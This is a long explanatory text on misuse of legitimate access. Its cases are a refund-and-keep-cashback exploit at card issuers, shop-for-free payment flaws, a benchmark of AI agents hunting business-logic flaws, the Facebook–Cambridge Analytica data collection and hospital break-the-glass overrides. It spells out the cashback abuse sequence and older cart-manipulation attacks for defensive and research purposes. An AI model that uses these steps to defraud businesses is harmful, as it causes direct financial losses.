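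Verizon recommends that employers review the recent activity of anyone with access to sensitive data who resigns or is dismissed, and says that this simple check has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. The check is sensible, but it finds people who take data as they leave more readily than people who stay for years and sell a few records a month. The recorded cases may therefore overrepresent departing employees as well as undercount misuse overall. Closer monitoring would find more of the misuse by people who stay, but it would also raise more false alarms.

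The effect of under-detection on the 3.4% depends on how much harder misuse is to detect than other breaches. If contributors missed the same proportion of both, the share would be unaffected. The relationship can be written in terms of odds, meaning the number of misuse breaches divided by the number of other breaches:

true odds = recorded odds × (fraction of other breaches recorded ÷ fraction of misuse breaches recorded)

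The 2026 data records 766 misuse breaches and 21,858 others, a ratio of about 1 to 29. If other breaches were five times as likely as misuse breaches to enter the dataset, misuse would actually make up about 15% of all breaches. If they were ten times as likely, the share would be about 26%. Some outside attacks, such as long-running espionage, are also very hard to detect, which lowers the estimate.

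Nobody has measured that ratio, and Verizon does not claim that its sample represents all breaches. Misuse of legitimate access is a small share of the breaches that organizations detect and report, but its share of all breaches is unknown.

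## Keeping the cashback after returning the goods

Customers can misuse valid access too. Many card companies pay customers a percentage of each purchase as cashback, and most shops let customers return goods for a full refund. If the card company doesn't take back the cashback when the refund arrives, a customer can buy something, return it and keep the cashback. This is business-logic abuse, which means using an application's legitimate functions in an order, amount or combination that defeats its business rules.

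Rashid and Rath (2026), in *Refunded but Rewarded*, tested six US card issuers where they already held accounts to see whether they could keep the cashback on returned goods. They made purchases of under $50 each, redeemed the rewards and returned the goods in the normal way. The method worked fully at two issuers and partly at a third. They label the issuers A to F rather than naming them. Six accounts are too few to show how common the flaw is, but they allow a useful comparison of designs.

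### A profit on zero net spending

Issuer A's debit card paid 5% cashback in a category the customer chose each month, up to about $50 a month. Suppose a customer spends $1,000 in that category, just enough to reach the cap, then cashes out the reward and returns everything.

| Step | Typical check | Net spending | Reward balance | Reward cashed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The card is valid and the account holds enough money | $0 (pending) | $0 | $0 |
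| Settlement | The final charge matches the purchase | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Reward | The category qualifies and the cap has room | $1,000 | $50 | $0 |
| Redemption | The reward balance covers the request | $1,000 | $0 | $50 |
| Refund | The shop accepts the return and the refund does not exceed the price | $0 | $0 | $50 |

The customer correctly passes every check, because they own the card, have earned the reward by the time they redeem it, and have a right to return the goods. Yet they end up with $50 after spending nothing, and can repeat this monthly, for up to about $600 a year.

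Cashback at Issuer A usually became available within minutes or hours of settlement, so a customer could move it to another account long before returning the goods. The issuer did not adjust the cashback after full or partial refunds. Rashid and Rath calculate that if 1% of a million customers did this every month, the issuer would lose about $6 million a year. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how many customers do it.

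They reported the flaw to Issuer A in October 2025 through its private bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting security problems. The company confirmed it as a known vulnerability in January 2026. Issuer A may therefore have already known that the rule was missing, and may have judged the losses too small to justify a quick fix.

### The same refund at six issuers

| Issuer | When the customer can redeem the reward | What the issuer does after a refund |
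|---|---|---|
| A | Soon after settlement | Nothing |
| B | At the end of the billing period | Nothing, if the refund comes in a later period |
| C | Soon after settlement | Takes the reward back immediately |
| D and E | At the end of the billing period | Take the reward back at the end of the billing period |
| F | Soon after settlement | Takes the reward back at the end of the billing period |

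Issuer B did have a rule about refunds, but it covered only one billing period. At the end of the period, Issuer B calculated the reward and automatically credited it to the customer's bill. Returning goods in the same period would have reduced the reward. But many shops accept returns for 30 days, so a customer could buy goods in one period and return them in the next, after Issuer B had paid the reward.

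Issuers C, D and E take back the reward even if the customer has already spent it, which can leave a negative reward balance. This debt never expires, and the customer must earn enough new rewards to cover it before redeeming any more.

Issuer F also creates a negative balance, but its customers can redeem a reward weeks before the issuer takes it back. A customer who redeems the reward, returns the goods and stops using the card can keep the money indefinitely. Rashid and Rath rate Issuer F as only partly sound for this reason, and rate C, D and E as robust.

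The difference between Issuers C and F is smaller than those ratings suggest. By Rashid and Rath's description, a customer of either issuer could redeem a reward, return the goods and stop using the card. Issuer C reacts to the refund faster, but the customer already has the money by then. The faster reaction only protects other rewards, because the debt immediately blocks the customer from redeeming them. At Issuer F, the customer can keep redeeming them until the billing period ends.

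### Two invariants

An invariant is a condition that a system should keep true whatever its users do. Rashid and Rath propose two for reward programs. Both depend on a customer's net spending and net reward:

NetSpend(U) = sum of (a − x) over all of customer U's settled purchases

NetReward(U) = B(U) + R(U)

Here a is the price of a purchase, x is the amount refunded on it so far, B(U) is the customer's current reward balance, and R(U) is the total the customer has already redeemed.

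**Reward Integrity** requires that customers never receive more in rewards than the program's rules allow on their net spending:

NetReward(U) ≤ f(NetSpend(U), program rules)

The function f gives the largest reward permitted for a given amount of spending. For a program that pays a flat 5% with no cap, f is 0.05 times net spending, or zero if net spending is negative. In the Issuer A example, net spending is $0 after the return, so the permitted reward is $0, but the net reward is $0 + $50 = $50, which breaks the condition.

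**Refund Reward Consistency** requires that, for every purchase with x > 0, there is a bounded time Δ after the refund by which the system has marked the purchase as refunded and Reward Integrity holds again. An issuer may therefore process refunds overnight or once a month, but it can't ignore them.

### Taking the reward back

To satisfy both conditions, the issuer has to record which purchase earned each reward. When the customer returns part of a purchase, the issuer takes back the same fraction of the reward:

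clawback = (amount refunded ÷ original price) × original reward

When a customer returns goods in stages, the software should base each deduction on the original reward. Suppose a $100 purchase earns $5, and the customer makes two returns of $40 each. Each return should reduce the reward by 40% of $5, or $2, which leaves $1 for the $20 of goods the customer kept. If the software instead took 40% of the remaining reward each time, the second return would deduct only $1.20, and the customer would keep 80 cents too much.

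This formula preserves Reward Integrity. After refunds totaling x on a purchase of price a, the remaining reward is the original reward times (1 − x/a). The original reward was at most the reward rate times a, so the remaining reward is at most the rate times (a − x), the reward permitted on what the customer kept. Adding up all the purchases gives the condition for the whole account.

The issuer must also let the balance fall below zero. In the $1,000 example, the customer has already cashed out $50 when the refund arrives, so the clawback takes the balance from $0 to −$50. The customer's net reward is $50 − $50 = $0. The next $1,000 of purchases that aren't returned brings the balance back to zero. If the software didn't let the balance go below zero, the customer would keep the $50, as at Issuer A.

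This calculation treats a debt as if the issuer had collected it. A customer who abandons the card formally satisfies Reward Integrity but still has the $50. Rashid and Rath assume that issuers won't let customers close an account with a negative balance, but keeping the account open doesn't make the customer use the card again.

The formula can also be too harsh. Suppose a customer of Issuer A spends $2,000 in one month and earns $50 in cashback instead of $100 because of the cap. The customer then returns half the goods. A proportional clawback takes $25, although the remaining $1,000 of spending would have earned the full $50 by itself. An honest customer might consider this unfair. Rashid and Rath acknowledge that their method is conservative when a cap applies.

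An issuer could avoid most of these problems by holding back the reward until the customer can no longer return the goods. But some shops accept returns for a year or longer, and customers like to get their rewards quickly. Rashid and Rath suggest that issuers that calculate rewards in batches hold them for 7 to 14 days after the billing period, then claw back rewards if refunds arrive later.

### Why the issuer doesn't need to know the motive

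When two customers ask to redeem their cashback, one may plan to return the goods and the other to keep them. At that moment, this is a case of hidden purpose, as when the Walgreen pharmacist looked up a customer's prescriptions.

The cases differ in what can be detected and undone afterwards. A return produces a refund, which the issuer receives and can match to the purchase, but the pharmacist's curiosity might never leave a record. The issuer can also reverse the reward, at least on its books, while no one can undo what the pharmacist learned.

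The issuer doesn't need to know why the customer returned the goods. A customer who returns a coat because it doesn't fit and one who never wanted a coat have both spent nothing in the end, so the clawback correctly applies to both. The pharmacy, by contrast, did need to know the reason for a lookup.

Issuer A therefore lacked a history-dependent rule, one that takes earlier events into account. Such a rule also differs in form from a permission. An authorization check can only allow or deny a request, but the issuer needs to allow the refund and deduct $50.

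### Paying for a cheap order and receiving an expensive one

Researchers have known about flaws of this kind since at least 2011, when Wang, Chen and colleagues published *How to Shop for Free Online*. The paper examines online shops that collect payment through an outside service such as PayPal, Amazon Payments or Google Checkout. The shop and the payment service each see only part of the transaction, and a shopper can exploit this.

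One of their attacks worked on Interspire, shop software that more than 15,000 businesses used. A shopper put a cheap item in the cart, clicked the Google Checkout button, and then added expensive items before paying. Google charged for what was in the cart at the click, but Interspire created the order from what was in the cart after payment. The attack consisted only of ordinary actions, adding items and paying, done in an unexpected order.

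Other attacks were less like the cashback case because they involved altered messages. In a test shop the researchers had set up, a shopper changed the amount sent to PayPal and paid $1.76 for an item priced at $17.76. The shop's invoice still recorded the full price. The researchers also used such flaws to order goods from real shops, under a lawyer's guidance. The vendors fixed all the flaws the researchers reported.

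Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote down the rule that these attacks broke. A shop should mark an item as paid if and only if the shop owns the item, the shopper's payment to that shop is guaranteed, the payment covers only that one item, and the amount equals the price. They then used a program to check part of Interspire's code against this rule. The program found every flaw they had already found by hand in that code, as well as unexpected new attacks. It could not rule out attacks that needed longer sequences of steps.

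Three years later, in *Detecting Logic Vulnerabilities in E-Commerce Applications*, Sun, Xu and Su built a tool around a similar rule and found flaws in 12 of 22 payment modules. Eleven of the flaws were new. Their rule also required the payment to be in the right currency. The 2011 version required the amount to equal the price but did not mention currency. They exploited this gap at a real shop by paying for a notebook in US dollars when the price was in pounds, and later paid the difference.

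### One label for two kinds of flaw

The cashback flaw is a business-logic error. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, groups these errors under category CWE-840. According to the category's page, *Business Logic Errors*, they are hard to find automatically because they usually involve "legitimate use of the application's functionality". MITRE treats the category as a loose grouping and tells analysts to classify real flaws under more specific entries.

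OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its first Business Logic Abuse Top 10 in 2025. OWASP (2025) explained in a conference abstract that its existing lists focused on technical errors and left out flaws in business workflows. The new list describes an application as a set of states, such as "paid" or "refunded", with permitted transitions between them. Rashid and Rath place Issuer A's flaw in the class "Lifecycle & Orphaned Transitions Flaws", because a refund should lead to a reward adjustment but never does.

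The ten classes, as reported by IT Brief UK, also include "Missing Roles and Permission Checks". Wallarm, a security company whose chief executive contributed to the project, names the classes differently in its *OWASP Top 10 Business Logic Abuse*, but its list also includes broken access control. Wallarm's example is a set of flaws found in 2025 in the drive-through systems of Restaurant Brands International, which owns Burger King. One function issued access tokens without checking who was requesting them.

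That flaw has little in common with the cashback flaw. The drive-through system should have refused the request for a token on its own, and an ordinary authorization check would have been enough. At Issuer A, by contrast, every request should succeed, and the fault is in what the software does afterwards. CWE-840 mixes the same two things. It includes workflows that a program fails to enforce, but also an authorization flaw in which a user changes an identifier in a request to reach someone else's data. (Both catalogues also cover missing limits on the number of actions.)

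A count of business-logic flaws therefore can't measure how much harm permissions are unable to prevent. In many of these flaws, a simple rule is missing, which supports the view that permissions often fail because somebody wrote them badly.

### Why scanners miss these flaws

A vulnerability scanner tests an application by sending it suspicious inputs and looking for signs of a known problem. For example, it might enter a database command into a search box to see whether the database runs it. No application should allow this, so the scanner can detect the flaw without any information about the business.

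In the cashback method, the customer sends only ordinary requests, and the software handles each one without errors or crashes. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on the company's policy. Another company might let customers keep their rewards on returned goods as a perk, and its software would behave exactly like Issuer A's, so a scanner could not detect which company had a flaw.

OWASP's archived guide *Testing for business logic* raises almost the same question as Rashid and Rath, which is whether a customer who earns loyalty points on a transaction and then cancels it keeps the points. According to the guide, testers could not automate such work and would have to rely on their own skill and knowledge of the business. There are now two ways to challenge that advice. An AI agent could try to infer the business's rules, or the developers could state them in a form that a program can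 check.

### AI agents that have to guess the rule

In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested how well AI agents find business-logic flaws. Their benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 real flaws disclosed in open-source software between January 2025 and March 2026. They removed product names and other clues so that an agent could not simply recall a published flaw. Each agent made two attempts at each flaw, one with access only to the running application and one with access to the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

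| Model | Running application only | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |

The best agent succeeded in less than a quarter of its attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent found the flaw the researchers had in mind, so finding a different, real flaw did not count.

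The most common reason for failure, in about 35% of the failed attempts, was that the agent did not work out the rule. In one application, users with read-only access to a project were not supposed to be able to get its unpublished releases. Claude Opus 4.8 worked this out without seeing the source code. GPT-5.4 had the same access and reported four real defects, but it never realized that the release was unpublished or that read-only users should not have it.

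Restoring the names and versions of the products being tested raised the agents' success rate on 20 of the flaws from 21% to 41%. Some agents remembered past flaws in the product, and others remembered how its functions worked. Agents can evidently use knowledge of a product in place of some reasoning about its rules, but they wouldn't have that knowledge of a company's private software.

Yang and colleagues also chose ten flaws that all six agents had missed and allowed 60 minutes and $50 for each attempt. They added two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of its 20 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3, but seven of the ten flaws remained unsolved. OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, so the benchmark can't show how well it would have done. The scores in the main test should therefore not be taken as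 an upper limit on what AI can do.

AnonVul also mixes the two kinds of flaw. Its leading example is a flaw in Graylog, a program for managing logs. Users could create access tokens for their own accounts, but Graylog did not check whose account a token was for, so an ordinary user could create one for an administrator. A rule that compared the requester with the account's owner would have stopped this without any record of earlier events.

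### Developers who write the rule down

*Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach and relies on people to state the rules. Its tool, also called Anota, lets a developer annotate a program's code to specify, for example, that only an administrator may reach a certain section or that a function may read files only from one folder. Anota monitors the program as it runs and crashes it whenever it breaks an annotated rule.

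A fuzzer is a testing program that generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. It normally overlooks business-logic flaws because the program keeps running. Anota turns a broken rule into a crash, which the fuzzer can detect.

The researchers tested a fuzzer with and without Anota on 35 flaws in applications that are vulnerable by design. It found all 35 with Anota and none without it. Even when the researchers gave it the exact inputs that triggered the flaws, the fuzzer without Anota missed them because it had no way to detect that the resulting behaviour was wrong.

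They then tested the tool on 47 known flaws in real software, and it found 43. One of the researchers wrote the annotations after reading the code and documentation, knowing what type of flaw to expect but not the details. Knowing the type made the test easier than ordinary work, where nobody knows what is wrong. But the researchers also examined popular projects without a known flaw to look for, spending about an hour annotating each, and found 22 new flaws. That experiment produced only two false alarms, which they attributed to their limited understanding of the projects.

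People other than its inventors can also use the method. Eleven students with no experience of Anota each annotated six unfamiliar applications, and their annotations exposed the known flaw in 55 of 66 cases. Seven of the 11 failures involved a single application, where the students had to understand which functions required a login, something a developer of that application would probably have known already.

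These results are the strongest evidence in this area that much of what a business intends, meaning the purpose for which its developers provided each function, can be written as rules. Developers can often state that purpose in a line of code. AnonVul and Anota used different flaws and methods, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Still, the agents failed most often at working out a rule, and Anota relies on a person to supply the rule.

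Anota has not been tested on a flaw like the cashback one. Wang, Görz and colleagues use the term "business logic" so broadly that it covers 27 of the 40 entries on a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Most of the flaws they found involve leaked secrets, files outside the permitted folder, injected code or missing access checks. A developer could in principle add an annotation that stops the program whenever a customer's net reward exceeds the permitted amount, but the fuzzer would still have to buy something, redeem the reward and return the goods in the right order. One of the four known flaws that Anota missed required a similar sequence, in which one user invites another, who registers and then changes the first user's password. Anota could detect that flaw only after the researchers gave the fuzzer a valid invitation to start from.

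Someone also has to think of the rule before writing an annotation for it. Wang, Görz and colleagues concede that a developer who knows a function needs protection can protect it without any testing. Annotations are more useful when a developer knows the rule but not all the ways the program might break it, as with a refund that arrives after the billing period has closed. They would not have helped the pharmacy, because an annotation can refer only to facts that the program holds.

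## Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's permitted data access

A program can enforce rules only on data it still controls. In 2014, an app developer used Facebook's official tools to collect the profiles of tens of millions of people, then supplied personality scores based on those profiles to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook's software allowed the collection but could not control how the data was used afterwards.

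The developer was Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge. His app, GSRApp, was also called "thisisyourdigitallife". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Cambridge Analytica in 2019. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, the app collected data from its 250,000 to 270,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by then and never answered the complaint, so the FTC accepted the allegations as fact, as Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission*.

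### How an app could read the profiles of its users' friends

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to others. Facebook launched version 1 of its Graph API in April 2010 so that outside developers could build games, quizzes and other apps using Facebook data. When someone installed an app, Facebook displayed a list of the data the app requested, which could include data about the person's friends. If the person agreed, Facebook sent the friends' data too, without asking the friends, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019).

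A developer could get dozens of kinds of information about each friend this way, including birthday, religion, photos and work history. Friends could opt out, but sharing was on by default, and the opt-out setting was on a separate page from Facebook's main privacy settings. People who had restricted their posts to "Friends" might reasonably have thought that only their friends could see those posts.

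By the FTC's figures, each GSRApp user exposed roughly 200 others. Facebook's estimate was higher, at up to 87 million friends worldwide, including about 622,000 in Canada. Only 272 people in Canada had installed the app, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc* (2019). Nobody in Prince Edward Island had installed it, but 2,818 people there had friends elsewhere who had.

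Kogan needed the app's users mainly as a training set. They received a few dollars to complete a survey and let GSRApp download their profiles. He used their answers and their "likes" of public Facebook pages to train an algorithm to predict personality from likes alone. He could then score the users' friends, who had never taken the survey. SCL Elections, a company affiliated with Cambridge Analytica, supplied US voter records, and Kogan's company matched the scores to them. The first contract, signed in June 2014, covered 11 states, and a second, in January 2015, covered the other 39.

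### Software, terms and promises

Facebook's software, its terms for developers and the app's promises to its users each set different limits on what Kogan could do.

| Step | Facebook's software | Facebook's developer terms | What the app told its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading app users' profiles | Allowed if the user agreed | Allowed if the app needed the data | It would not download identifiable information |
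| Reading friends' profiles | Allowed if the app user agreed | Allowed if the app needed the data | In one version, it would anonymize the list of friends |
| Passing scores and data to Cambridge Analytica | No check | Forbidden | In one version, it would never share data with companies |

After half of the participants refused to let GSRApp collect their data, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise to the surveys that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads directly to a profile. Asking users for permission had worked quite well as a safeguard before the false promise, but the software recorded only that a user had agreed and had no information about whether the user had been told the truth.

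The other version in the table, a promise to use the data "purely for research purposes", comes from an undated screenshot that Kogan gave Facebook. The screenshot refers to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service, while the FTC's quotation comes from surveys run through a company called Qualtrics, so different participants may have seen different promises. Facebook could not produce its own record of what they saw.

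Facebook's terms limited developers to data they needed to run their app or improve the user's experience of it. The terms also banned them from passing any Facebook data to an advertising network or data broker, even in anonymous or derived form. A personality score computed from someone's likes is derived data, so the ban covered the scores Kogan gave Cambridge Analytica. He also gave the company some of the underlying profile data in the spring of 2015.

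The collection itself probably broke the first of these rules. Facebook's reviewers concluded in May 2014 that the app was not using the data it requested to improve the user's experience. But the software did not check whether the app needed the data, so it kept answering the app's requests. This was authorized misuse, because Facebook had granted the access for features inside apps and Kogan used it to build a database of voters.

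### What a permission to read leaves out

Once Facebook had sent a profile to Kogan's server, he could copy, analyse or sell it without making another request to Facebook. Facebook's permissions could not stop him, because they applied only to requests.

This problem is harder than the one with the Walgreen pharmacist, who already had a personal reason when she opened the customer's record. A developer might decide to sell data a year after requesting it, so even a check that correctly identified the developer's purpose at the time of the request could not have determined what would happen to the data.

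Kogan first registered his app for his university laboratory, and he kept its permissions when he began using it commercially. In July 2014, he deleted from the app's description a statement that it would not use data commercially. Facebook did not disable the app until December 2015.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains more fully what went wrong. In her view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as friendship or medicine, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. The norms specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Suppose someone uses Facebook to show her friends which bands she likes, and a political consultant receives the same list to predict her personality. The recipient and the terms have changed,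 even though the information is the same.

A permission can specify who receives information and what kind, but it can't enforce terms about what the recipient does with it afterward, such as "for research only" or "do not pass this on".

Contextual integrity also casts doubt on the first step, in which a quiz app received the profiles of people who had never used it. Facebook would reply that its published policies described this sharing and that users had agreed to them. Resolving that dispute under the theory requires evidence of what users expected, and terms that few people read are weak evidence of that.

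### The permission that Facebook removed

On April 30, 2014, Facebook introduced version 2 of the Graph API, under which apps could generally no longer read data about their users' friends. More than 99% of the people whose data GSRApp collected were friends of its users, so the same restriction a few months earlier would have protected nearly all of them.

Recruiting everyone in the data to use the app would also have made the project far more expensive. Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate spent just over $500,000 on the app and the analysis, or about $2 for each person who used the app. The data covered at least 30 million identifiable Americans. At the same price per person, recruiting all of them would have cost nearly $60 million.

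This strongly supports the view that the permissions were badly written. Many of the friends had chosen to share their information only with friends, and the software could have used that setting to limit the app's access. In 2009, the Canadian privacy commissioner had recommended that Facebook stop giving apps any data about people who had not added the app themselves. Facebook declined, and the commissioner settled for a system in which apps had to ask their users' permission for each category of data. Facebook lacked a rule against sharing such data in 2014 because it had already rejected one.

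Even then, Facebook applied the new rule only to new apps. Existing apps could keep using version 1 until April 30, 2015, as announced in Facebook's *Version 2.1* (2014). Kogan's app already existed, which the FTC said made him an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica.

On May 6, 2014, Aleksandr Kogan applied for continued access to the data he already had and for access to much more. Facebook refused the next day, but the refusal did not affect his access under version 1, and Cambridge Analytica's surveys ran that summer. The year's notice gave honest developers time to rewrite their apps, but Facebook could have withheld it from an app that its own reviewers had just rejected.

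Facebook told the public in 2014 that developers' access to friends' data would end. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, more than two dozen other developers kept that access after the deadline under private arrangements with Facebook, some until June 2018.

Narrowing the permission could not have protected the app's own users. Under version 2, an app could still read a user's likes if Facebook's reviewers approved and the user agreed. Users seldom refuse such requests. In *What to Expect on April 30*, a notice to Facebook developers, Cross (2015) reported that people approved commonly requested permissions, such as email address and birthday, more than 97% of the time. A dishonest researcher could still have recruited a quarter of a million people and sold their data. Facebook could have prevented this by giving apps no data, but that would have disabled every honest app that relied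 on the data.

The UK's data protection regulator found that developers could keep the data they had acquired before the change, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### Terms, reviews and deletion demands

Before version 2, Facebook relied mainly on its terms, which developers accepted by ticking a box. It generally did not screen developers or their apps. An automated tool tested whether each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check what the policy said. GSRApp failed this test twice and had a working link within a day each time. Facebook told the Canadian regulators that reading every app's policy would be "too costly". This is plausible, since the platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012, but Facebook had chosen to admit them all.

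Facebook could punish a developer for breaking its terms, but only after discovering the violation. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook punished developers inconsistently, based partly on how much money they brought in. Such enforcement is unlikely to deter a developer who doesn't expect to be caught, and it did not stop Kogan.

App review worked better. Under version 2, any app that wanted more than basic information first had to pass review. Reviewers used the app to check whether the data was "tied to a direct purpose within your app" (Facebook, 2015). Between April 2014 and April 2018, they rejected 51% of 590,827 requests in full and another 5% in part. They also turned down Kogan's app within a day, a month before he signed his contract with Cambridge Analytica's affiliate. If that decision had applied to his existing access, it would have stopped most of the scheme.

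But reviewers can see only how an app behaves, not what its developer does with the data elsewhere. If Kogan had built a quiz that used people's likes to show them an entertaining personality profile, the data would have served a direct purpose within the app, and he could still have sold it. As with the hospital audits that Tschantz and colleagues modelled, a review can sometimes rule out a legitimate use, but it can't show that a legitimate use is the only one.

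Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC over similar practices, Facebook had to hire an independent assessor to examine its privacy program every two years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook never told the assessor that it considered a developer's financial value when enforcing its terms, so the assessments left out one of the program's main weaknesses. Facebook also kept such poor records that when it investigated developers' misuse of data in 2018, it could not determine where most of the data had gone.

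Facebook did not demand deletion until *The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using the data. Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had deleted it, but the FTC alleged in 2019 that individuals or other entities still had the data or models based on it. Like the "treatment" label on a request for medical records, a certificate of deletion depends on the honesty of whoever provides it, and Facebook had no technical way to check that the data was gone.

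The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019) alleged that Facebook knew of the improper sale of user data by December 2015 but until March 2018 continued to describe such misuse to investors as hypothetical.

### Orders, penalties and settlements

All three of the FTC's charges against Cambridge Analytica concerned false statements. One was about a promise to survey participants regarding identifiable information, and the other two were about claims regarding a data transfer agreement between the EU and the US. The FTC did not have to show that anyone had broken into Facebook or exceeded a permission. If the surveys had made no promise about identifiable information, the FTC would have needed a different argument for the first charge.

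The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and, according to the FTC's summary, all associated work product. Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Including the algorithms was sensible because a trained model keeps much of the profiles' commercial value after they are deleted. These orders are stronger than Facebook's demands because breaking them has legal consequences. But they came about four years after Kogan handed over the data, when the election was long over and other people may have made copies.

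In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and change its operations to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their information. The penalty equaled about 33 days of its 2018 revenue. It can't have caused the switch to version 2, which came five years earlier. The 2012 order was a fairer test of whether such settlements work, and it did not prevent Kogan's collection two years later. The UK fine was £500,000, which Facebook took in every ten minutes or less at its 2018 rate of revenue. Facebook paid that fine without admitting liability, according to Hunton.

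In a case that began in 2018, shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors, who have a legal duty to oversee the company's compliance with the law. The shareholders argued that the board had failed to stop repeated privacy violations, and later that it had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They sought at least $7 billion. After one day of testimony in July 2025, the parties settled for $190 million, which insurers are to pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). A Delaware court approved the settlement on April 7, 2026, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026).

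The settlement looks like a weak deterrent. It is less than 3% of what the shareholders sought, and the directors don't pay it themselves. Because shareholders sued on the company's behalf, the money compensates the company rather than the people whose profiles Kogan collected. The settlement also requires changes to board policies on director conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. The whistleblower policy could be useful if it reveals problems that the company's assessors never hear about.

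The largest penalty came on October 21, 2026, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay the state $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty. The jury had found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Some of the statements concerned hate speech and misinformation, so the penalty was not only for the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta plans to appeal. Its lawyers had argued that the jury did not find that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

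Canadian courts have disagreed about whether Facebook obtained meaningful consent. A federal judge dismissed the privacy commissioner's case in 2023, and the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal on March 19, 2026, and reserved judgment, according to CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that took part in the hearing.

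## Emergency access to hospital records and the audits that follow

When Facebook stopped apps from reading the profiles of their users' friends, the change mainly affected developers, who had to rewrite their software. A hospital that narrows its permissions takes a greater risk, because a doctor who is wrongly locked out of an unconscious patient's record may give a drug that causes a fatal allergic reaction. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, warn that blocking legitimate access can lead to deaths, which is why hospitals often give their staff wide access. The hospitals then use logs and audits to find the people who abuse it.

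### Why the permissions stay wide

A hospital can't easily predict who will need which record. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) notes that residents and medical students change departments as often as once a week, so a rule based on departments would soon be out of date. A radiologist may need the record of a patient she never meets. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues) quotes an estimate that an average of 150 people have access to a patient's record during a hospital stay.

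Wrongly refusing access to a record can also do much more harm than wrongly allowing it. Suppose one request in a thousand is improper and there is no way to identify it automatically. Refusing all thousand makes sense only if one act of snooping does more harm than 999 wrongful refusals. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, contrasts health care, where the rule is to allow access when in doubt, with nuclear plants and railway signals, where the rule is to deny it.

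Wide access carries risks even when no employee snoops. Parrish (2026), in *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, points out that if any authorized clinician can query a database on demand, so can anyone else who gains authorization. In nearly half of US states, police can search prescription databases without a warrant, even though these databases began as tools for prescribers.

### Breaking the glass

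Many hospitals compromise by writing rules for predictable cases and providing an override for the rest. This override, called break-the-glass access, opens a restricted record immediately, but the user must state a reason and the access is reviewed later. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can use, though not discreetly.

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man whom the physician on duty has never treated. When she tries to open his record, she sees a warning that she has no recorded link to this patient and that the hospital will log her access. She enters "emergency treatment" as the reason, and the record opens.

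The scope of an emergency override depends on the hospital. HL7, an organization that writes standards for health software, lists four options. The override can open a single entry (such as one laboratory result), one patient's record, or several patients' records for one login session. It can also open the records to all users at a site at once, which might be useful after a major accident.

The computer logs the access. At the University of Michigan Health System, each log entry in the CareWeb record system contained the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action. When a user overrides an access restriction, the log should also include the reason they gave. A privacy or compliance officer can later compare that reason with other evidence, such as when the ambulance arrived. If the reason looks false, the officer questions the employee, and the hospital may discipline or dismiss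 them.

Norway's written rules are strict. *Fact sheet 14*, part of the Norwegian health sector's guidance on information security, allows hospitals to let authorized users grant themselves access, provided the users document why. The hospital must then follow up each incident as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from normal procedure. If the patient's life or health is at stake, staff may even open information that the patient has asked them not to see.

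An override lets a user open a record that would otherwise be blocked, as long as they enter a reason. The computer can't verify that reason, as with any declared purpose, but a nurse who opens a record out of curiosity has to enter a false reason under her own name.

### When the override becomes routine

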